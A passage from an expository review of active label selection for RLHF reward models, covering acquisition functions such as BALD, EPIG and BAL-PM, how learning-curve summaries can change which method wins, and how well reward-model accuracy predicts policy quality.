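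Rank correlation and accuracy can also order models differently. Spearman's correlation squares the distance between each response's true and predicted rank, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones. With eight responses, a model that swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on gets 24 of the 28 pairs right and has a correlation of 0.905. A model that only moves the worst response up to fifth place gets 25 pairs right but has a correlation of 0.857. Under best-of-8, the second model also picks the best response, while the first picks the second-best.

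Measures can also disagree in experiments. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that randomly flipping training labels had little effect on accuracy up to a point. But flipping 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset made the model better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the noise made an overconfident model more cautious.

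*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty in simulated control, with 60 queries per task. The paper's own method matched or beat the others on held-out log-likelihood, averaged over 12 tasks. In a separate test on one walking task, it had the lowest calibration error, but an actively trained ensemble had the lowest Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Policies trained with the reward models from all five active methods reached about the same final performance.

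### Choosing labels for a stated target

An acquisition function can take the evaluation distribution into account from the start. BALD can't, because it measures information about the model's parameters, whatever the model will later have to predict. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead. Written side by side, the two scores for a candidate pair x are:

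BALD(x) = average over y of { H[θ] − H[θ given x, y] }

EPIG(x) = average over x\* and y of { H[y\* at x\*] − H[y\* at x\*, given x, y] }

H is entropy, θ is the parameters, and y is the candidate's unknown label. EPIG adds x\*, a target pair drawn from a distribution the user specifies, and its unknown label y\*. It measures how much a label on x should reduce uncertainty about the label on a random target. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by David MacKay in 1992.

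Consider again the company with the medicine chatbot, and suppose that its pool also contains requests for poems. Two reward models disagree about every medicine pair, one giving a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Another uncertainty, unrelated to the first, affects every poem pair, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. BALD gives a medicine pair 0.37 and a poem pair 0.49, so it asks about poems. If 90% of the target pairs concern medicine, EPIG gives the medicine pair 0.20 and the poem pair 0.04. (All these figures are invented.)

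In some models, a growing set of labels can provide unlimited information about the parameters but almost none about the predictions that matter. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian process, a flexible model of an unknown function, by placing more and more observations ever further from the region of interest. They also found that BALD did worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs for it to select. With 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did worse than random sampling.

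In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat BALD by a wide margin and still did well when the researchers drew the targets from the pool instead of the real task. These were classification tasks, with no reward model or policy.

EPIG's target pairs don't need labels, so a developer could sample them from the current policy even if the labelled pairs had to come from an older pool. In classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it compares each candidate with many targets. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG also doesn't account for the value of learning a model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it generalises.

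EPIG can focus on the responses that the policy writes, but it doesn't account for how much a wrong choice between them would lower the policy's quality. It gives a reduction in uncertainty about a near-tie the same weight as an equal reduction for a pair where the wrong choice would matter much more.

### Fisher-information selection on fresh prompts

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*, select pairs by their information about parameters. They treat the last layer of the reward model as a linear model and calculate the Fisher information of a batch, a matrix that measures how precisely the labels would determine the layer's weights:

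I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here d is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. D-optimality chooses the batch for which this matrix has the largest determinant. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so a predictable pair contributes about a fifth as much. Variety among the pairs also raises the determinant. With two features, two even pairs that both differ by 1 in only the first feature give a determinant of zero. If one pair instead differs by 1 in only the second feature, the determinant is 0.0625.

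Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality to G-optimality partly because it doesn't require specifying the points at which predictions should be precise, but their rule, like BALD, therefore has no target distribution. That may do less harm here than in a deep network, because parameters and predictions are closely linked in a linear model.

The experiments compared eight selection methods on two Anthropic datasets, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data had 40,000 prompts with 10 responses each. In each round, a method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from roughly 20,000 candidates. An existing reward model, called the golden reward model, supplied the labels and also served as the true reward in the test.

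The test measured Spearman's correlation and best-of-500 reward on 2,000 separate prompts with 500 responses each. D-optimality and a variant that accounts for earlier labels did best on both measures and varied least across five runs. Both methods also did better with smaller batches. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

Agreement between the two measures strengthens the result, since one depends on the whole ranking and the other on a single pick. The fresh prompts rule out leftover bias, and scoring against the golden model's rewards avoids the ceiling that noisy test labels would impose. But the test estimates how well a small reward model imitates a larger one on responses from an unchanged language model. The 500 responses per prompt would also allow a separate score for pairs of strong responses, since the best 50 alone form 1,225 pairs.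 Others could run this check because Shen and colleagues have released their code and embeddings.

### An early negative result with ensembles

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to select human-feedback labels actively while fine-tuning a language model. They were motivated by the amount of work labeling takes, estimating that one person working full-time would need more than four years to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each.

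One experiment used a language model with 417 million parameters and a pool of 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random and chose the one with the highest score, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The three active rules were uncertainty sampling, the variance of an ensemble's predictions, and Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random and selects the option with the highest reward according to that member. No active rule gave significantly higher accuracy than random sampling, either on 50,719 separate Reddit comparisons or on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

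To find out why, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth to calculate the ensemble's error on every pair. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

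The test also left little room for a gain. A model of this size trained on the entire pool reached only 61.8% (±3 points) on the Reddit test. Selection was also weak, because it took the best of only 16 candidates, while Shen and colleagues had 20,000 available in each round. Gleave and Irving note that newly generated pairs might be more informative than any in a fixed pool. Their result is good evidence against this kind of ensemble on this dataset, but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

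Neither study trained a policy, so the accuracy, rank correlation and best-of-500 results don't cover responses from a policy optimised against the reward model. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning led a language model to produce gibberish that the reward model scored highly. To see whether actively chosen labels make such failures more or less likely, researchers would need to optimise a policy against each reward model and judge its responses.

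## How learning-curve summaries can change the winner

For each method, an active selection experiment produces a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labels used, and papers usually reduce that curve to one number. If the curves cross, two researchers can name different winners from the same results by summarizing the curves differently, even if they agree on the test pairs and the performance measure. The choice of summary rarely matters if one method is ahead at every budget.

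*The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) reviewed 306 papers from 2017 to 2024 that tested active learning methods. Of these, 271 plotted learning curves, which readers must compare by eye, and 169 compared scores at the final budget. Only 26 compared how many labels each method needed to reach a given performance, although the purpose of active learning is to save labels.

### Two curves that cross

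Suppose an experiment gives these held-out accuracies (invented figures):

| Labels | Active selection | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 800 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The simplest summary is the final-budget score, which is 0.74 for active selection and 0.70 for random sampling. It leaves out the first three rows, where active selection mostly scores lower.

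The area under the learning curve, or AULC, uses every row. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the label budgets and s₁, s₂ and so on the scores, then

area = Σ (nᵢ₊₁ − nᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2

The area under the active selection curve is 100 × 0.575 + 200 × 0.64 + 400 × 0.71 = 469.5. Dividing by the range of 700 labels gives a normalised AULC of 0.671, which is the average height of the curve. Random sampling gets 0.667, so active selection wins narrowly.

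A log-scaled AULC replaces each label count with its logarithm before computing the area. The steps from 100 to 200, 200 to 400 and 400 to 800 labels all have equal width because each is a doubling. The normalised area for active selection is therefore the plain average of 0.575, 0.64 and 0.71, which is 0.642, so random sampling wins with 0.653.

Label saving compares the curves horizontally, by the number of labels each method needs to reach a chosen score. Random sampling reaches 0.70 at 800 labels. Active selection scores 0.68 at 400 labels and 0.74 at 800, so a straight line between those points reaches 0.70 at about 533 labels, 33% fewer than random sampling. The winner changes if the chosen score is 0.64, which random sampling reaches with 200 labels and active selection with 300.

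| Summary | Active selection | Random sampling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 800 labels | 0.74 | 0.70 | Active |
| Linear AULC, 100 to 800 labels | 0.671 | 0.667 | Active |
| Linear AULC, 100 to 400 labels | 0.618 | 0.643 | Random |
| Log-scaled AULC, 100 to 800 labels | 0.642 | 0.653 | Random |
| Labels needed for 0.70 | 533 | 800 | Active, 33% fewer |
| Labels needed for 0.64 | 300 | 200 | Random (active needs 50% more) |

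These figures are all correct. The two AULCs differ because they weight the budgets differently. The scores at 100 and 200 labels, where random sampling is ahead, make up 29% of the linear AULC and 50% of the log-scaled one. Stopping at 400 labels also shifts the comparison toward random sampling, because it removes the part of the curve where active selection leads by the most.

Label saving is also sensitive to small errors in the scores wherever a curve is nearly flat. If random sampling had scored 0.71 at 800 labels instead of 0.70, it would have reached 0.70 at 700 labels, and the saving would have fallen from 33% to 24%. If it had scored 0.69, it would not have reached the target, and the experiment could have given only a lower limit on the saving. Interpolating with straight lines on a log axis also changes the results, from a 33% saving to 37% and from a 50% penalty at the lower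 target to 41%.

### The Active Learning Challenge score

*Results of the Active Learning Challenge* (Guyon, Cawley and colleagues, 2011) describes a competition that ranked entrants by a log-scaled score. Entrants started each of the six two-class classification tasks with a single labelled example. They bought further labels with virtual cash and had to submit test predictions before each purchase.

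The organisers measured each set of predictions by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. They then plotted AUC against the logarithm of the number of labels. Lan, Shi and colleagues (2011), in *An Active Learning Algorithm Based on Parzen Window Classification*, who came fifth, give the formula for the final score:

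score = (ALC − A_rand) / (A_max − A_rand)

ALC is the entrant's area under this learning curve, A_rand is the area for random guessing, and A_max is the area for perfect predictions at every budget. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 requires perfect predictions from the first label onwards. If the invented accuracies above were AUCs, active selection would score 0.283 and random sampling 0.307. Rescaling against the guessing level doubles the gap between them but can't change their order, so random sampling still wins only because of the log axis.

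The log axis gives early labels even more weight when it starts at one label. One task had 17,535 training examples, and on a log axis from 1 to 17,535, the stretch up to 21 labels takes up 31% of the width. Lan and colleagues chose their first 20 examples to label at random, because they did not expect their classifier to be accurate with fewer. Nearly a third of their curve on that task therefore did not depend on how well they chose examples.

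*Active Learning and Experimental Design with SVMs* (Ho, Tsai and Lin, 2011) compares several ways of querying on the six practice datasets. On HIVA, buying every label at once scored 0.320, compared with 0.177 for buying random examples in batches that doubled in size and 0.083 for uncertainty sampling.

In their paper, the AUC was 0.530 with one label and 0.790 with all of them. Buying all the remaining labels at once leaves only those two points on the curve, and the straight line between them has an average height of 0.66, which the formula converts to exactly 0.320. Buying in batches adds points in between, which on this dataset were well below the line, so an entrant could raise the score by measuring less often. The same thing happened on two of the other five datasets. Comparing methods at the same label budgets removes this problem.

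Their results also give little support for ranking active querying above or below random querying in general. Their own best rule, which chose mostly examples near the boundary between the classes and some further away, had a higher average score than random querying on three datasets and a lower one on the other three.

### Can one ratio describe the whole curve?

Kath and colleagues propose a summary, the speed-up factor, that should depend less on where an experiment stops. It is the number of labels a method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the number random sampling needs to reach the same performance. A factor of 0.67 means the method needs 33% fewer labels, and 1.1 means it needs 10% more.

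To estimate it, they fit curves of the same shape to both methods and let only the horizontal stretch differ. One of their two formulas is

performance = a × (1 − exp(c − x/b))

Here x is the number of labels added since the start, a is the performance with every example labelled, and c sets the starting point shared by all methods. Only b differs between methods, and the speed-up factor is the active method's b divided by random sampling's. In the paper's illustration, b is 150 for active learning and 600 for random sampling, so active learning needs a quarter as many added labels to reach any given level of performance.

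The tests covered audio, image, text and tabular data and seven query methods, including random sampling. Moving the stopping point changed the factor less than it changed AULC. Once the curves level off, each further round adds nearly the same area to each method's AULC, which makes the methods look more alike. If an experiment continues until the whole pool is labelled, all methods have the same training data and the final-budget score can't distinguish them.

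The drawback is the assumption that the ratio stays roughly constant. Two curves that are stretched copies of each other can meet at the start and approach the same ceiling, but they cannot cross in between. In the invented example, active selection needs twice as many labels as random sampling to reach 0.60 and a third fewer to reach 0.70. A single factor would hide the main finding that the better method depends on the budget.

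Kath and colleagues found the ratio fairly stable in their experiments, but none of their datasets contained preference comparisons. Lan and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on very few labels can be unreliable, which makes random sampling hard to beat at first. A reward model that selects its own comparisons has the same problem and may waste its early labels before it starts to select well, which is also a reason to expect its learning curve to cross the one for random sampling.

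*To Label or Not to Label* describes a learning curve with four parameters instead of one, including separate parameters for early performance and achievable accuracy. These can show that one method starts better and another finishes better.

### What BAL-PM's 33% and 68% measure

The best-known label saving for language-model preferences comes from BAL-PM, a method Melo and colleagues published in June 2024. They claim it needs "33% to 68% fewer preference labels" than random sampling. Both figures measure how many fewer labels it needs to reach a given reward-model log-likelihood, and neither involves a policy.

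BAL-PM addresses the redundancy in batches chosen by BALD, which scores each pair separately, as if the model would be retrained after every label. The Reddit pool has about 93,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so if the models' predictions differ on one pair of summaries, they may well differ on several others for the same post. With batches of 320 pairs, only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and some posts appeared more than ten times.

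BAL-PM therefore chooses the pair with the highest value of

U(pair) + β × H(chosen prompts plus this one)

U is the BALD score, calculated from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. H is an estimate of the entropy of the chosen prompts, which is higher when the prompts are more spread out in the language model's internal representation of text. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

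Entropy is hard to estimate from a small set of chosen prompts, so BAL-PM also uses the prompts still in the pool. Leaving out constants, a candidate prompt x contributes

log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

D(x) is twice the distance to the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, chosen or not, and n(x) is the number of chosen prompts within that neighbourhood. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and d is a constant. A prompt in a sparse region starts with a high value, which falls each time the algorithm picks a nearby prompt. With the published settings (k = 13, d = 1 and β = 0.01), the first nearby pick lowers the prompt's total score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. For comparison, a BALD score is at most 0.69.

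Within a batch, the algorithm updates these counts but not the BALD scores, so it doesn't need to retrain anything between picks. Almost every batch it chose contained only distinct prompts. The entropy term loses influence as unfamiliar prompts run out, and the choice depends more on disagreement between the models.

Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit and news comparisons as Gleave and Irving, who had found no benefit from active selection. They collected about 24,000 labels in 75 rounds and retrained the ensemble from scratch each time. Their method, BAL-PM, beat random sampling, BALD and three variants of BALD that add randomness to its choices on both test sets. Plain BALD helped on the news articles, but on Reddit it again did no better than random sampling, which supports the redundancy explanation.

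The saving was 33% on separate Reddit comparisons and 68% on the news articles, which were not in the pool. The same labels and reward models produced both figures, so the size of the saving depended heavily on the evaluation distribution. Base models with 70 and 140 billion parameters gave savings of 32% and 31% on Reddit, close to the 33% for the 7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment.

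There are two reasons to be careful with these percentages. First, the Reddit log-likelihoods lie mostly between about −0.63 and −0.61, compared with −0.69 for guessing. On a curve that flat, a small vertical gap becomes a large horizontal one. Second, Melo and colleagues averaged the results over five seeds and smoothed the curves using earlier points.

The label count also excludes the validation set, which the experiments used to decide when to stop training and to choose settings such as β. This set contained 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than any method selected. All the methods had access to it, so the comparison between them is still fair. But a company starting without labels couldn't reproduce the set-up with 16,000 judgements instead of 24,000. It would have to pay for a validation set as well or manage with a much smaller one.

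Melo and colleagues leave the effect on policies to future work. Their result is good evidence that avoiding near-duplicates helps a reward model predict preferences on these datasets, but it doesn't show that a developer could train an equally good chatbot with a third fewer labels.

### Why policy curves need more care

The obvious horizontal axis for a reward model's learning curve is the number of labels. The curve for a policy trained in simulation has at least two possible axes, the number of labels and the number of environment steps, which are the individual actions the policy takes during training.

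Suppose a simulated robot trains for a million steps and receives 800 labels at a steady rate during the first 400,000 (this and the following examples are invented). Its return can keep rising over the remaining 600,000 steps as the policy gets better at maximising a reward model that no longer changes. The area under a curve of return against steps therefore depends on how fast the policy trains as well as how useful the labels are. That may suit an engineer if robot time is expensive, but it doesn't measure label efficiency.

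Researchers also can't measure the value of 400 labels from the middle of this run, because the robot's policy is still only partly trained when it has received 400 labels, after 200,000 steps. To find out what a budget of 400 labels can achieve, they have to stop labelling there and train another policy for the full million steps. With four budgets, two selection methods and ten seeds, that means 80 training runs.

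Returns also need rescaling before anyone can average them over tasks, since one task might pay up to 1,000 and another up to 50. A common solution is normalised return. Researchers train the same algorithm on the true reward and divide the return of the preference-trained policy by the return of this reference policy:

normalised return = return with the learned reward / return with the true reward

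If the policy's return is 700 and the reference policy's is 1,000, the normalised return is 0.7. Regret compares the policy with the best possible policy, but normalised return compares it with the reference policy the algorithm trained, so the value can exceed 1 if that reference policy trained badly.

The ratio also doesn't correct for the return of an untrained policy. If an untrained robot already gets 400 on this task, its normalised return is 0.4 before anyone has labelled anything. Subtracting 400 from both returns, as the Active Learning Challenge did with the guessing level, would reduce the 0.7 to 0.5. The correction wouldn't change which method wins on one task, but it could change which wins on an average over several tasks, because it changes how much each task contributes.

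Averaging over seeds can hide failures. Suppose one method scores 700 in all ten runs, while another scores 800 in nine and zero in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 720, so a chart of the averages would show it slightly ahead throughout. But a team that can do only one run would have a 10% chance of getting a useless policy from it.

Collapses during training are even harder to see. If ten runs all reach 800 and then fall to zero at different times, the average drops by 80 at a time and seems to show a gradual decline that no individual run had. Plotting every run is the simplest way to check. Reporting each run's best point would hide the collapses completely, and developers who don't know the true reward couldn't reliably find that point.

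### What to fix before looking at the results

Researchers who see crossing curves before they choose a summary can usually find one that favours their method, even without meaning to. They should choose the budget range before seeing the curves, based on what the people paying for labels could afford. If a hospital can pay a doctor for only 300 comparisons, active selection's lead at 800 labels in the first example is irrelevant to it. At 300 labels, active selection has an accuracy of 0.64 and random sampling about 0.655.

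The scale of the label axis should reflect uncertainty about the labeling budget. Linear AULC is the average performance if every number of labels in the range is equally likely. Log-scaled AULC is the average if every doubling is equally likely, so a budget between 100 and 200 labels is as probable as one between 400 and 800. Log scaling seems reasonable for a method meant for projects of very different sizes. For policies, researchers also have to decide whether the horizontal axis shows labels or training steps, and how long to continue training after the last label.

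Measuring label saving requires a target level, which is safer to set in advance from a pilot study or a practical requirement. Using the score that random sampling reaches at its last budget is a common-sense choice, but it makes the result depend on one noisy point and tends to put the target where the curve is flattest. Reporting the saving at a few other levels also helps, because a change from a penalty to a saving would reveal that the curves cross. Some runs may never reach the target, and dropping them would make an unreliable method look better. If three runs need 300 labels, 500 labels and more than the maximum of 800, the mean is unknown but the median is still 500.

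A study that follows both a reward model and a policy, as Melikidze and colleagues do, needs to make these choices for each curve. The two curves may also need different numbers of seeds. Suppose both methods start each seed with the same labels, and the difference between their AULCs has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. Five seeds would give a standard error of about 0.009, more than twice active selection's 0.004 lead on linear AULC in the first example. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 would take 100 seeds, which is rarely feasible for a policy.

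## How well reward-model scores predict policy quality

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict a policy's quality from its reward model's score. Even testing the policy is an imperfect check on the reward model, because it isn't clear how much the result depends on the training algorithm, the network and other settings (*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

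Several groups have measured how well reward-model scores predict policy quality. They build or collect many reward models, optimise a policy against each one, and correlate the reward models' scores with the policies' scores. None used active selection. Their reward models differ in label noise, training data, size or origin, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about the effect of changing which comparisons people label.

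### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on about 105,000 comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. For each algorithm, they optimised one policy against each reward model. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs from ten policies.

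Their measure of policy quality is the share of the possible gain that a policy achieves:

share of gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is the average true reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model, and π\* the policy that the same algorithm produces with the true reward. If J is 1.0 for π₀, 2.5 for π and 3.0 for π\*, then π gains 1.5 over the starting policy and π\* gains 2.0, so π achieves a 0.75 share of π\*'s improvement. Wen and colleagues call this share an estimate of regret, although higher values are better.

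Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a Pearson correlation with policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-N (N = 1,280) and 0.64 for PPO. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If the relation is linear, accuracy explains about 57% of the variation in policy quality under best-of-N and 41% under PPO. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

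A developer who chooses the most accurate reward model gets a better policy, on average, than one who chooses at random, but often misses the best one. Wen and colleagues scored the policy from the most accurate model 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, while picking one of the nine models at random would average 0.31.

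The PPO figures are also unstable. An appendix that varies the KL penalty using the same reward models reports a Pearson correlation of 0.70 and a Spearman correlation of 0.48 at a penalty of zero, the setting in the main experiment. Raising the penalty to 0.05 increased the Spearman correlation to 0.67 but made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce one of the best policies.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict if errors were simple. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much of any gain in learned reward is real. They solve for this share numerically, but it has a short formula, with a as the accuracy:

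real share = sin²(180° × (a − 0.5))

If a reward model's errors are independent noise, an accuracy of 60% gives a real share of about 10%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. More optimisation then never lowers the true reward. In the experiments, though, reward models of similar accuracy behaved quite differently. When one model was used as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-N drew more candidates. When another was used, it fell for nearly all the imperfect models. Their errors therefore can't all have been independent noise, and this could not be detected from accuracy alone.

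### Which test pairs predict the policy

These correlations changed when Wen and colleagues replaced the RewardBench responses with ones from the policy's own starting model. Spearman's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, so on-policy test pairs did not consistently improve the correlation.

The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and one of the best responses with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses, so mistakes among those responses do more damage. This explanation agrees with the four-response example.

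Under best-of-N, reward-model accuracy also predicted policy quality better when both were measured on the same type of prompt. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with policy quality on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. Under PPO this advantage disappeared, and the correlation for maths accuracy was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suspect that prompts of different types influence each other during PPO training.

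Wen and colleagues propose testing on more responses per prompt. Five responses make ten pairs, and accuracy over all ten had a Spearman correlation with policy quality of 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO, compared with 0.64 for both when they sampled only two responses. A newer rank correlation called ξ reached 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are small, about the size of the variation between resampled test sets. When they instead fixed the number of pairwise judgements annotators would have to make, extra responses still helped a little under best-of-N but gave no significant advantage under PPO.

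Calibration error was a much worse predictor of policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Better reward-model calibration after active selection is therefore, on its own, little reason to expect better policies.

### RewardBench 2 under best-of-N and PPO

The largest study is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark that Melikidze and colleagues use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including maths, factual accuracy and safety. In most domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

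In one best-of-N study, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests other than the benchmark, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. A strong link is unsurprising, because picking a correct answer out of 4, as in the benchmark, is much the same task as picking one out of 16. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-N gains on code and maths.

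The results were very different when Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model with 17 reward models. Averaged over nine tasks, the model scored 54.1 before PPO, and an existing version trained with DPO scored 60.3. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but every reward model with a benchmark score between 49.8 and 68.5 produced a policy about as good as the DPO version, as long as the reward model matched the policy's set-up.

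Part of this flatness may come from reporting the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy over a variety of training settings. This hides any later decline, where a less accurate reward model should do the most harm.

A reward model's score mattered less than whether it started from the same language model as the policy and learned from the same prompts PPO used. Performance dropped significantly when either differed. With a different starting model, top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

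Switching to another accuracy benchmark wouldn't help, because the others also predicted PPO results poorly. Across the 17 reward models, scores on four other benchmarks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97. A different kind of test might do better. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines what reward models have learned about six dimensions of preference, and reports that its results correlate strongly with the performance of the resulting language models.

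### Nine policies judged by people

All the policy scores so far came from automatic tests or other reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human preferences with a large set of responses that a program can mark right or wrong.

To check the benchmark, Frick and colleagues used nine well-known reward models to train nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained with DPO, but here the labels came from the reward models. Each reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The nine policies and a few comparison models then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website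 where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues used these votes to calculate a score for each model. The starting model scored 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
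| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena results. Of the measures they tried, accuracy predicted those results best. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.80, when they judged each reward model mainly by its weaker categories of prompt. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Rankings on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results.

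The overall accuracies and Arena scores in the table have a correlation of 0.71, but with only nine models, a couple of them can change it a lot. Leaving out the two Athene models reduces it to 0.28. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, including the one trained with the third most accurate reward model.

The benchmark also includes best-of-N tests with up to 32 responses per prompt. On a set of coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. These tests predicted the Arena results less well than accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues think they may be useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation. DPO uses a fixed set of responses, so it gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes than PPO does.

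### A perfect ranking with a weak signal

Low reward variance is one known cause of the low correlations under PPO, besides ranking errors. It occurs when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's own responses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy writes responses X and Y about half the time each and almost never writes Z. X is the best response and Z is the worst. One reward model scores X, Y and Z at 0.52, 0.50 and −1, which ranks them perfectly. Another scores them at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, so it wrongly ranks Z above Y and gets two of the three pairs right.

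Training raises the probability of X in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average score. X scores only 0.01 above the average of X and Y under the first reward model, and 0.4 above it under the second. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, a training step of size 1 raises the share of X from 50% to 50.25% with the first model and to about 60% with the second. Nearly all of the first model's range goes to scoring Z, which the policy doesn't write, below X and Y. Reward variance over X and Y is 0.0001 for the first model and 0.16 for the second. Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 40 would remove the difference, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

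The main experiment by Razin and colleagues is closer to active selection than the other studies here, because it varies which comparisons a reward model learns from. They trained five reward models. Between 0% and 100% of the prompts came with on-policy pairs, and the rest with existing pairs from UltraFeedback. The same larger reward model labelled everything. Three of the five show the pattern:

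| Share of on-policy training pairs | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | 76.2% | 75.8% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on on-policy pairs | 58.7% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Reward variance | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

They then trained policies with a method similar to PPO. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of reward variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

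These correlations rest on only six reward models, and one of them, which is perfectly accurate but has compressed scores, lowers the correlations for accuracy alone. In the other five, on-policy accuracy and reward variance rise together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped the policy. The warning about UltraFeedback accuracy is better supported, because the reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback pairs but inaccurate on-policy trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

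This seems to conflict with the finding by Wen and colleagues that on-policy test pairs gave no consistent benefit, likely because the two groups made their reward models differently. Random label flips make a reward model worse on all kinds of responses, so almost any test pairs will show the decline. Changing the training pairs can make it better on some responses and worse on others, in which case the result depends on which responses the test contains.

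Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train some starting policies better than another reward model does, and train others worse. In their experiments with four public reward models and several small language models, the reward model that gave the highest true reward changed with the language model. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true reward.

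### The accuracy paradox

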